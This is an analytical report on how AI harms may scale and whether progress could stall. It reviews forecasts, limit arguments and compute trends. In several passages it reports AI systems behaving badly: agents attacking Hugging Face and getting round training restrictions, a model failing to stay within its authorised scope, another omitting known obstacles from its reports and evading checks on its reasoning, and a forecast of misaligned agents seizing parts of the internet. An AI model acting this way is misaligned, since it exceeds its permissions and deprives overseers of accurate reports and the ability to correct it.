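More recent results also suggest that models' persuasiveness is growing slowly. The March 2025 GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, and the models in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments moved it by about 13. The comparison is loose because the topics and participants differed. There may also be a limit to how far anyone's mind can change in one conversation, however good the argument. Falling prices and a larger audience are therefore stronger reasons for concern about persuasion than more powerful models.

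### Progress that reduces harm

Defenders can use better and cheaper models too. If an attack on a company's network costs $17, the company can test the network for the same price, and it can do so first and without needing to hide. It then has to fix the flaws it finds. Cheaper discovery of flaws probably favours defenders where software updates itself, but it favours attackers where no update exists, as with an old scanner that a hospital has to keep running.

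Better models also make fewer mistakes. This should reduce the harm from bad medical advice or faulty code, but it helps criminals too. With a more accurate model, for example, the group that used Claude for espionage in 2025 would have had fewer results to check.

Safeguards have also improved, as GPT-6 Astra's higher refusal rate showed. The number of people who can misuse a closed model could therefore fall even as its abilities grow. Open-weight models benefit much less from these safeguards.

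Helen Toner, who studies AI policy at Georgetown University, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when an ability first appears at the frontier and when almost everyone has access to it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that this spread is very hard to stop, because the cost of a given ability keeps falling, and that society should use the buffer to prepare. Pilz and colleagues likewise want the leading developers to test for dangerous abilities early and share the results with governments.

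The buffer helps defenders only if it lasts long enough for them to make repairs. On the assumptions above, they have between four and seven months from the release of GPT-6 Astra. A software company can fix a serious flaw in that time, but parts of the British government will need years. Pilz and colleagues add that in some fields, such as biology, even a stronger model may not find a cure for what a weaker one helped to make.

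### How each harm would respond

Whether a harm grows gradually or suddenly affects how much warning people will get. The table gives the most likely pattern for each concern.

| Concern | Likely response to progress | What could make it fall |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Steady rise as attempts get cheaper, with jumps when new victims become worth attacking | Owners find and repair flaws first |
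| Biological weapons | Little change, then a jump once beginners can complete every step | Tighter control of materials |
| Persuasion | Slow rise with better models, faster with wider use | People avoid or distrust AI persuaders |
| Jobs | Gradual rise, with jumps when AI no longer needs checking | New kinds of work |
| Wellbeing | Depends on design and the number of users | Safer responses |
| Loss of control | A jump once systems can evade people's attempts to stop them | Better training and containment |

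The risk of AI-assisted biological weapons is likely to have a threshold, because making a weapon requires success at every stage. In the 2025 laboratory trial, about 5% of beginners with AI completed all three core tasks. If the tasks were independent and equally hard, each beginner would have had a 37% chance of completing each one. Doubling that chance would raise the overall rate to about 41%, an eightfold increase. Real tasks are neither independent nor equally hard, but the example shows how researchers could measure little uplift from AI one year and a great deal soon afterwards.

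The effect on jobs also has a threshold, though a milder one. While an agent produces acceptable work on only some projects, an employer has to pay someone to check all of its work. Once errors are rare enough to tolerate, the checker's job can disappear too, and a small improvement in the model could be enough to make them that rare.

For wellbeing, improvements in chatbots could outweigh the added harm from wider use. On OpenAI's difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share of unsatisfactory responses fell from 23% to 9% between two versions of its model. If ordinary conversations improved by the same proportion, the number of users in distress would have to grow to about 2.6 times its current level to cancel out the gain. A company could also undo this improvement by making its chatbot more flattering to keep people using it.

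Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose its influence through a long series of small improvements in AI, without a sudden jump. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and customers. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If AI did most of the work, governments could raise their taxes from AI companies and would have less reason to listen to voters. Companies that kept people in charge would lose business to those that didn't. Each change would make the others harder to resist, because firms that profited from AI could use the money to influence politics.

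The mechanism is plausible, and competitive pressure to hand decisions over to AI already exists. But the argument depends on AI becoming a better substitute for people in almost every role, which is far beyond what the employment data show. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that people could keep an income by owning capital or through redistribution, though they think this would not preserve people's influence. Statistics offices already measure labour's share of income, and a sustained fall in it would be an early warning.

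### Forecasts of serious damage

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the most specific of the year's prominent forecasts. According to Rai's summary in *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*, he said that a more capable group of agents, misaligned in the same way as those that attacked Hugging Face, could take over large parts of the internet within 6 to 12 months, which means between March and September 2027. They would use a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers that their owners can't easily reclaim, and the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

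In Dublin in October, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the year's incidents early warning shots and said that current systems could not yet cause damage on the scale that might become possible in the coming years. But he too thought major incidents could come as early as 2027 if companies and governments failed to improve their security.

Hassabis was describing the systems of October 2026, and Amodei was describing a more capable group that did not yet exist, so both could be right. They differ mainly in how specific they are, since Amodei gives a mechanism, a date and a sum of money, whereas Hassabis gives only a year. In Rai's account, neither gives a probability, and a 2027 without incident would not refute a claim that something "could" happen.

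Amodei's forecast requires an attack far more damaging than any recorded in 2026. Americans reported losses of nearly $21 billion from all internet crime in 2025, so a single incident causing even $200 billion in losses would equal almost ten years of internet crime at that rate. The agents would also have to keep control of the machines while the world's security companies tried to remove them, which the Hugging Face attack did not test. But hundreds of agents cooperated in that attack without being told to. The forecast justifies preparation, but there is little evidence for its timing.

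The available probabilities don't settle the question. Rai reports that experts in the Delphi study gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks a 12% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years, even with practical countermeasures. NDTV had reported 10% for AI in general without further safeguards. One risk can't be more likely than all the risks together, so either the two figures measure different things or one report is mistaken.

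In August 2026, leaders of Anthropic and Google joined OpenAI, Microsoft and dozens of other organisations in an open letter on AI-enabled attacks. They asked hospitals, companies and public bodies to replace outdated software and strengthen their sign-in systems, and warned that there might be only months left to do so.

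## Theoretical arguments that progress must stop

Forecasts like Amodei's assume that AI systems will keep improving. Some researchers argue that a fundamental obstacle makes this impossible, at least for language models.

To show that progress must stop, one has to specify a level of ability and show that either no affordable system or no system of the current type can exceed it. The claim that language models don't really understand anything doesn't specify such a level, since a program might break into a bank without understanding banks. The claim that no model can do something yet is only about current models. An argument also fails if the same reasoning would rule out something machines already do.

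### What human brains prove

The standard reply to claims of impossibility is that human brains exist. A brain is a physical object that runs on about 20 watts, and people use theirs to write software, run companies and do original science. A physical object can therefore have those abilities, and nobody has shown that only living tissue can.

This refutes the view that human-level ability is physically impossible for a machine, but few critics hold that view. It leaves open whether anyone can build such a machine at an affordable price, and whether training a neural network on text is a way to do it. Similarly, birds showed that heavier-than-air objects can fly, but people who copied their flapping wings crashed.

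Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) object in *AI Risk Skepticism* that many things AI does today would have seemed impossible a generation ago. This is a good reason to distrust confident claims of impossibility, but it can't show what is wrong with any particular proof.

### Errors that accumulate

In March 2023, Yann LeCun presented a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" at a debate at New York University. An autoregressive model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. LeCun supposed that every token has some probability *e* of taking the answer off course, with no way back. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

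*P* = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. The same formula applies to an agent that has to get every step of a task right.

| Accuracy per step | Task length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws an optimistic conclusion from the same formula that LeCun read pessimistically. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% looks like a tiny gain on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long. Progress can therefore seem to stall on short tests while the length of the tasks a model can finish is still growing quickly.

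The formula sets a limit only if developers can't reduce *e* below some minimum and errors go uncorrected. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps, but running its code reveals nine out of ten mistakes and it can redo those steps. Then only about 0.1% of steps end in a lasting error, so the agent can handle about 690 steps instead of 69, even though the model is no more accurate. Some tasks may well have a minimum error rate, because checking can't reveal a requirement the client forgot to mention.

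Sinha and colleagues tested how errors build up in practice. They gave models a list that paired common words with whole numbers, then named one word per turn. The model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total, which requires no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this experiment, was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still free of mistakes. A constant error rate of about 4.5% per turn would produce the same decline.

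The error rate was not constant, however. The researchers edited the conversation history to vary the number of wrong answers, and found that models, including larger ones, made more mistakes when the history contained their own earlier mistakes. This is worse than LeCun assumed, because his formula treats each error as independent of the last.

"Thinking" models, which developers train by trial and error to write out their reasoning before they answer, did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers a model could add up in a single response with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could add no more than six. Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432 and GPT-5 could add 2,176. GPT-5's result corresponds to about one lasting error in 9,800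 steps. These models still write one token at a time, so they improved without abandoning the design that LeCun had called doomed. However, a pocket calculator can do this task perfectly, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for long tasks in the real world.

### Do agents have a half-life?

METR's results on software tasks provide evidence on more realistic work. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that a simple rule fits them quite well. An agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a human, so its success rate has a half-life. If it completes half of all one-hour tasks, it should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks.

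On this rule, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the lengths were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given how noisy the data are. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps, that an error at any step can make the whole attempt fail, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. LeCun's formula describes the same situation. But the half-life had been doubling every seven months, so the data showed no sign of a floor on the error rate.

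Ord withdrew the idea of a constant failure rate in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts a new analysis in which an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. The analysis uses a curve with an extra number, *k*, which is 1 if the risk is constant and below 1 if it falls. Ord reports a *k* of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. The table applies these values to three workers who all complete half of the tasks of a given length.

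| Worker | Success on tasks a tenth as long | Success on tasks ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Constant risk (*k* = 1) | 93% | 0.1% |
| AI agent (*k* = 0.6) | 84% | 6% |
| Human (*k* = 0.37) | 74% | 20% |

If these curves are right, LeCun's formula is much too pessimistic about very long tasks and somewhat too optimistic about short ones. Ord cautions that the task lengths at which agents are 99% reliable, which matter for much useful work, remain "deeply uncertain".

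But the curves may not show what happens within a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, points out that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10% chance of getting through each hour of a hard one, and half the tasks are easy. It completes 50% of one-hour tasks. It completes 81% of easy two-hour tasks and 1% of hard ones, for an average of 41% rather than the 25% that a single constant rate would imply. The risk of failure therefore seems to fall as a task goes on, even though it is constant for each kind of task.

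Running the same task twice can help separate the two explanations. In this example, two attempts at a one-hour task have a 41% chance of both succeeding, the same as one attempt at a two-hour task. If the paired attempts succeeded more often than the single longer one, that would suggest that the risk rises during a task. Zhao found this pattern for five frontier models in an earlier release of METR's data, but in a later release the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. The finding also rests on assumptions that the data can't verify, and it might only mean that human working time is a poor measure of difficulty.

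So researchers don't yet know whether an agent's risk of failure rises or falls during a task. LeCun's argument instead requires that developers can't keep reducing the risk, and the evidence is against that. GPT-6.2 Astra typically worked for more than 15 hours to break into AISI's simulated company network, which an agent that could never recover from a mistake would be unlikely to manage. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* had already found, from failed runs, that newer agents adapted to mistakes much better than older ones, which repeated actions that didn't work. The newer agents still struggled when they had no feedback on whether they were on the right track, and LeCun's argument is strongest for that kind of work.

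### Is human-like intelligence too hard to learn?

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, make a much bolder claim. They say they have proved that nobody can build human-like intelligence by training a machine on data, whatever method they use. Their proof has five steps:

1. An imaginary engineer wants to train an AI system on examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors, and the engineer may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.
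2. The standard for success is very low. The engineer needs only a reasonable chance of finding a program that picks a human-like response slightly more often than random choice would.
3. Computer scientists have studied another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone has a supply of questions with yes-or-no answers and knows that either a short, fast program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to find out which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, meaning that the work required grows explosively with the size of the questions.
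4. Suppose the engineer had a fast method. Anyone could then feed it the questions and answers from Perfect-vs-Chance and check whether the resulting program beats guessing. That would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly.
5. Hirahara's result rules that out, so the engineer can't have a fast method.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that differs from people in an enormous number of situations. The existence of human brains does not refute their argument, because they accept, for the sake of argument, that thinking is a form of computation and that a human-like program exists. They argue that finding such a program would take an astronomical amount of time or data.

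Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the flaw is in the fourth step. The engineer's method was supposed to learn human behaviour, but the proof applies it to data from Perfect-vs-Chance, which may follow any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently, including patterns scrambled by encryption. A method could learn human behaviour very well and still fail on scrambled data. In that case it wouldn't solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and there would be no contradiction.

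Human behaviour has much structure that a learner can exploit. For example, a person's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow grammar. Without an argument that this structure doesn't help, the proof shows only that no method can learn every possible pattern, which computer scientists already knew.

Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would rule out tasks machines can already learn. Replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs, leaves the mathematics unchanged and leads to the conclusion that no machine can learn to label the photographs. Machines have been learning to do this since 2012. The same proof would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

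The low standard in the second step causes a similar problem. Almost every possible string of letters is gibberish, so a chatbot that answers a question with a relevant sentence already does far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that apparent human-likeness disappears under rigorous testing. Such tests do find many errors that people wouldn't make, but those errors don't show that performance is close to chance. Van Rooij and colleagues also allow that the problem may be solvable for trivially simple situations, and the theorem doesn't specify how complex a situation must be before learning becomes hopeless.

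Guerzhoy's objection is convincing. To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behaviour mathematically, show that this particular pattern is too hard to learn, and account for the built-in assumptions of learning methods, some of which may suit human behaviour well. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human-like AI is achievable, and nobody else has proved it.

### Errors that no model can avoid

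A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, prove that no training method can eliminate hallucinations completely. They assume that every question has exactly one correct answer, determined by a rule that a computer could follow, and they count any other answer as a hallucination.

Their proof uses a technique called diagonalisation. They list all the models and all the possible questions, then invent a rule under which the correct answer to the first question differs from the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second differs from the second model's, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong at least once. More training doesn't help, because the list can include each model at every stage of its training. Xu and colleagues also construct a rule that makes every model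 wrong infinitely often.

The theorem is sound, but it permits a model that is almost always right. Infinitely many errors can still be rare, just as there are infinitely many square numbers but only 1,000 among the first million whole numbers. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues that errors can be inevitable in theory and still too rare to matter. The rule in the proof is also artificial. It is designed to contradict the models, and no user has any reason to ask about it.

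The limit applies to any computer program that has to answer every question, and to people too if thinking is a form of computation. Some of the tasks that Xu and colleagues identify are impractical for anyone, such as listing every string of a given length made from two characters. At 50 characters, there are more than a quadrillion strings. Xu and colleagues say their main theorem doesn't apply when a model gets information from elsewhere, such as a search engine or a calculator, as AI agents routinely do. A model can also avoid an error by declining to answer.

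In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, three of them at OpenAI, trace some errors to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Many facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern. They calculate that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model fresh from this stage should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

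They trace other errors to how researchers score models. Most benchmarks award a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, so a developer who wants a high score will end up with a model that guesses. If benchmarks deducted nine points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the average score only when the model was more than 90% likely to be right.

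OpenAI compared two of its models on a test of factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, almost never declined to answer, and it got 24% right and 75% wrong. A small version of GPT-5 declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. The older model did slightly better on accuracy, the usual measure, although it made almost three times as many errors. Developers can therefore avoid many hallucinations if they accept a model that answers fewer questions.

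### Puzzles that models failed

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, reported an apparent limit on reasoning. The researchers gave thinking models four kinds of puzzle that could be made harder step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Thinking models beat ordinary ones on puzzles of medium difficulty, but beyond a certain point the accuracy of both fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that point, the thinking models began to write less reasoning, even though they had room for more. Giving them the correct procedure didn't help much.

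Critics soon found problems with the tests. Some of the river-crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people must share a small boat, had no solution, and the researchers had counted the models' answers to them as failures. The Tower of Hanoi requires 2ⁿ − 1 moves for *n* disks, so 15 disks require 32,767 moves, more than the models had room to write out. When one critic, Alex Lawsen, instead asked models for a short program that would generate the moves, they did well. Many textbooks contain such a program, so this is weaker evidence of reasoning than it seems.

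The criticisms don't explain every failure. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the tests. The models solved river crossings that had a solution, even with more than 100 pairs of people. But they still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, although an eight-disk solution takes only 255 moves and fits easily within the output limit.

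Sinha and colleagues interpret the Apple result as a failure of execution. The models evidently knew the right procedure, since they followed it for many moves before making a mistake. The ten-disk puzzle takes 1,023 moves, so a model that gets 99.9% of moves right will finish it 36% of the time, and one that gets 99% right will almost never finish. Accuracy could therefore collapse because errors accumulate, without any sudden loss of reasoning ability. If so, more reliable models should get further, as GPT-5 did in Sinha and colleagues' addition test. This interpretation doesn't explain why the models wrote less reasoning on harder puzzles, or why they failed after only a few moves on some of the other puzzles.

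### LeCun's case for world models

LeCun's broader argument, which doesn't depend on the error formula, is that human-level intelligence requires a world model, an internal model that predicts how actions would change the world. A person carrying a full cup through a door can foresee a spill and hold the cup differently. LeCun thinks a system trained mainly to predict text can't learn to do this well enough, because text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in more data through the eyes than the largest language models get from text.

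His favourite comparison is with teenagers, who can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while car companies have needed vast amounts of data to automate the same task. He proposes training systems on video to predict an abstract summary of what happens next instead of every pixel, since nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move. Such a system would plan by predicting the results of different actions and choosing the best action.

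There is some evidence for LeCun's view that this method is promising. In June 2025, his colleagues at Meta introduced V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. It could plan how to pick up and move unfamiliar objects in places it had never seen, with success rates of 65 to 80%. These results don't show that language models can't reach the same level.

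A robot controlled by a language model would count heavily against LeCun's claim if it learned unfamiliar household jobs with about as much practice as a person needs. Planning well in unfamiliar settings on a screen would also count against it, though less. GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, in the benchmark's standard setup, is some evidence of that kind, but the puzzles are far simpler than a kitchen. Frontier models learn from images and trial and error as well as text, so LeCun could say that developers are succeeding by moving away from pure language models. To make the claim testable, he and his critics would have to agree in advance on which systems count as language models.

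### Would a real limit remove present concerns?

These arguments differ in how much they could limit even if they were sound.

| Argument | Kind of claim | What it would limit if sound |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulating errors | An argument about one architecture | Long tasks without feedback |
| Intractable learning | A theorem about arbitrary data, applied to human behaviour without justification | Faithful imitation of people |
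| Inevitable hallucination | A sound theorem about computer programs | Perfect accuracy on every possible question |
| Collapse on puzzles | An observation of models from early 2025 | Long solutions written out move by move |
| Lack of a world model | A prediction about one architecture | Physical skills and planning by language models |

A limit on long tasks or planning would greatly weaken some forecasts. Agents that lose track of a task after a day are unlikely to replace whole occupations or carry out the takeover that Amodei described. LeCun's argument is only partly reassuring, because he expects other designs to reach human-level intelligence. If he is right, the danger from very capable systems might come later and from a different kind of machine.

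None of these arguments would remove concerns about abilities that people have already observed. A scammer can defraud a father by using AI to imitate his daughter's voice for two minutes. A model doesn't need a long chain of correct steps or an understanding of physics to change someone's opinion in a short conversation, or to give a flattering answer that makes them less willing to apologise. The theorem about hallucination even supports one present concern, since a hospital or court that relies on a model can never assume that the model has stopped making mistakes.

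Accumulating errors also would not stop a criminal who can keep trying. If one attack in 100 succeeds, LeCun's formula implies a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts.

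## Practical limits, and how predictions of a halt have fared

Progress could also stall even if no theorem rules out further advances. Developers might run short of training text, chips, electricity or money, or they might decide to stop. These limits are practical because spending and engineering can move them, but one that lasted twenty years would matter to most people as much as a fundamental limit.

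In November 2026, an expert panel from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that reports every five years, concluded that two of these limits had begun to take effect. The first finding listed by Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, is that scaling (training models with ever more computing power and data) produced the main advances of the past five years but "is running into data and compute constraints". According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, new high-quality data is running short and computing power for frontier models costs too much.

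However, the panel did not predict a halt. It expects developers to rely more on better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning. It also says that if the current pace continues, the next five years should be as surprising as the last five.

### A forecast from 2024

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, from 2024, is the most detailed study of these limits. The computing power used to train frontier models was then growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI estimated the largest training run each resource would allow by 2030. The table shows these estimates as multiples of GPT-4's training run.

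| Resource | Largest possible run by 2030, compared with GPT-4's |
|---|---|
| Electricity, across several American sites | 1,000 to 100,000 times |
| Chips | 5,000 to 300,000 times |
| Data | 3,000 to 10 million times |
| Time | 150,000 to 5 million times |

Time limits training because a model learns from its data in batches, one after another, and each batch takes at least as long as the chips need to pass signals to one another. A nine-month training run can therefore fit only a limited number of batches. Of the four limits, this one is the most nearly physical, and it is also the furthest from being reached.

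Epoch AI concluded that a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would probably be feasible by 2030, though it did not predict that anyone would pay for one. It found that electricity would likely be the first constraint and chips the second. A run that size would be as large a step up from GPT-4 as GPT-4 was from GPT-2.

Developers seldom publish the size of their training runs, so outsiders have to check the forecast indirectly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a list of its findings up to November 2026, reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3 times a year. Training runs had also been getting about 20% longer each year. Together these give growth of about 3.9 times a year, so the leading developers could have stayed close to the fourfold trend. But they can't keep lengthening their runs, because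 a model that takes more than a year to train would miss out on newer methods.

The world's supply of new AI computing power is growing more slowly than training runs, at about 2.5 times a year. A few companies can outgrow it only by taking a larger share. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, so their combined share can rise at most three- to fivefold. If training runs kept growing fourfold a year until the end of 2026 and then slowed to 2.5 times a year, the run that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030 would be delayed from late 2029 to 2031. So far, the forecast has held up well.

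### Text

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the web held about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, about 30 times as much as the largest known training set. Developers generally get the best results by enlarging a model and its training data in proportion. Using all of this text would support a model with 30 times as many parameters, which would take 900 times as much computation to train. If training computation grew fourfold each year, developers would reach that point around 2029. Stanford's 2026 *AI Index*, as reported in Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*, cites projections that high-quality text could run out between 2026 and 2032.

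One substitute is to choose text more carefully. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer datasets cut the computing power needed for a given score 12-fold, while newer model designs cut it 3.7-fold. But the largest runs used about a two-millionth of the computing power used to train GPT-4, and the tests were fairly easy, so the result may not apply to frontier models.

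Pictures and video are another substitute for text. Epoch AI estimated that they could add the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens, nearly as much as the text. Nobody knows how much training on them would improve a model's writing or reasoning.

Developers can also train models on text that other models have written. This works best when a computer can check the text. For example, a model can attempt the same mathematics problem a thousand times, and the developer can keep only the correct solutions. Epoch AI estimated that producing enough good material this way would roughly double the computing power needed to train a model. Where nobody can easily check the results, models may get worse as they train on each other's mistakes. A shortage of human text would therefore do the most damage to skills that are hard to check, such as the judgement that METR found lacking in November 2026.

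The forum essay *Slowdown After 2028* also suggests that training a model to reason by trial and error may mostly bring out abilities it had already learned from text. If so, this kind of training can't make up for a shortage of text.

### Chips and electricity

Customers already want more chips than suppliers can provide. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Chip supply is also growing quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped AI chips for Google with the computing power of 2 million Nvidia H100s, twice as much as in the previous quarter.

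Developers are also getting more out of each chip. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the underlying computing power grew 2.6-fold. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims better results on demanding tasks with fewer tokens.

For electricity, Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1, which Meta trained in 2024 using 27 megawatts. A run 5,000 times as large would need 5,000 times as much power if nothing else changed. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, simpler arithmetic to double that gain, and training runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would reduce the requirement 24-fold, to about 6 gigawatts. American power stations generated 477 gigawatts on average in 2023, so the country as a whole has enough electricity, but 6 gigawatts is a huge amount to deliver to one customer.

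Later estimates are similar. Epoch AI projected in April 2025 that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*, written with an electricity research institute, gives 4 to 16 gigawatts for the largest training runs of 2030. In September 2026, Epoch AI put the largest operating AI data centre, xAI's Colossus 2, at about 0.95 gigawatts. A data centre of that size would have to grow about sixfold to reach 6 gigawatts.

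Building data centres fast enough may be the harder problem. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that xAI built its first Colossus in 122 days, but very large data centres usually take one to three years, and Meta's planned Hyperion would take four to five. If developers waited to see the results from one data centre before building another ten times as large, and each took three years, computing power would grow only about 2.2-fold a year. The data-centre record up to June 2026 shows no sign of this slowdown.

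Developers can build their own gas or solar plants within three to five years, or split a training run between sites that draw on different grids. They also need permission to build. Constantin reports that American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. Developers can build elsewhere, but this takes time.

### Money

Money may well limit growth before any physical resource does. Anthropic's spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Three more years of this growth would take one company's spending to over $2.5 trillion a year, roughly 8% of the American economy, so the growth has to slow before 2030.

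Progress could slow much sooner if investors lose confidence. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta will invest more than $720 billion in 2026, nearly five times their 2023 total, according to Entrepreneur Middle East's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026). Yet the AI100 panel says that AI "is not yet paying its way", because its benefits don't show up in national statistics or in companies' returns. Newcomer reports that 80% of poll respondents at an industry summit in November thought AI was in a bubble. The poll was informal, but founders and investors have little reason to exaggerate this problem. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicted in 2025 that the main trends would continue until 2030, but it also lists investor sentiment among the most credible reasons they might not.

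A crash would slow progress at the frontier but not end it. If chips and methods kept improving at the rates Pilz and colleagues estimated, a developer with a fixed budget would still get about 3.6 times as much for its money each year. The figure might be lower, because researchers with less computing power would probably discover fewer new methods. A crash could also speed up the spread of AI capabilities, since bankrupt companies would sell their chips cheaply.

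*Slowdown After 2028* gives a more pessimistic forecast for developers, in which the computing power used in training grows three to four times more slowly, starting sometime between 2027 and 2029. Repeating the growth of the six years after ChatGPT's launch would then take another 20 to 25 years. The slowdown would give society far more time to prepare for better models, but it would not be a fundamental obstacle to progress.

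### Pauses that developers chose

OpenAI paused some of its model training more than once in 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face and later got round restrictions during training. In August it announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September it again paused training of its most capable models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access.

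In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. It said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what it had done.

Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, about seven weeks later. AISI's simulated attacks showed that it was more capable than GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it is also the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

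It is less clear that the delay made the model safer. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and monitoring, but the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. It was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading checks on its written reasoning.

A pause like this is not a fundamental obstacle, because the company that imposes it can lift it and its rivals don't have to join in. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 after OpenAI decided to shelve one model and before OpenAI released the next. Amodei has called for the whole industry to slow down so that companies can put safeguards in place, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). A government-enforced agreement could last much longer than one company's pause. But a slowdown that people adopt out of concern can't show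 that the concern was unjustified.

### Two predictions of a wall

In March 2022, Gary Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in the magazine Nautilus. He argued that larger models were getting better at predicting words without necessarily understanding them, and that the gains from scaling might not last. He thought trustworthy AI would need to combine neural networks with older kinds of software that follow explicit rules.

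GPT-4 came out a year after Marcus's "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" and was far more capable than any model available when he wrote it. If the title was a prediction that progress would soon stop, it was wrong. Some of his argument has held up better. Larger models still make things up, and agents now use calculators and run programs, which Marcus sees as vindicating the combination of neural networks with symbolic methods.

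Another supposed wall appeared in late 2024, when reports spread that larger training runs were bringing smaller gains. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (July 2025) said the industry had apparently recognised that scaling up training had "hit a wall", and that developers now hoped to make progress by letting models reason for longer. It said the gains from this had been smaller, and limited to science, mathematics, logic and coding, where answers are easy to check. It described GPT-4.5 as only a modest improvement, and found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician.

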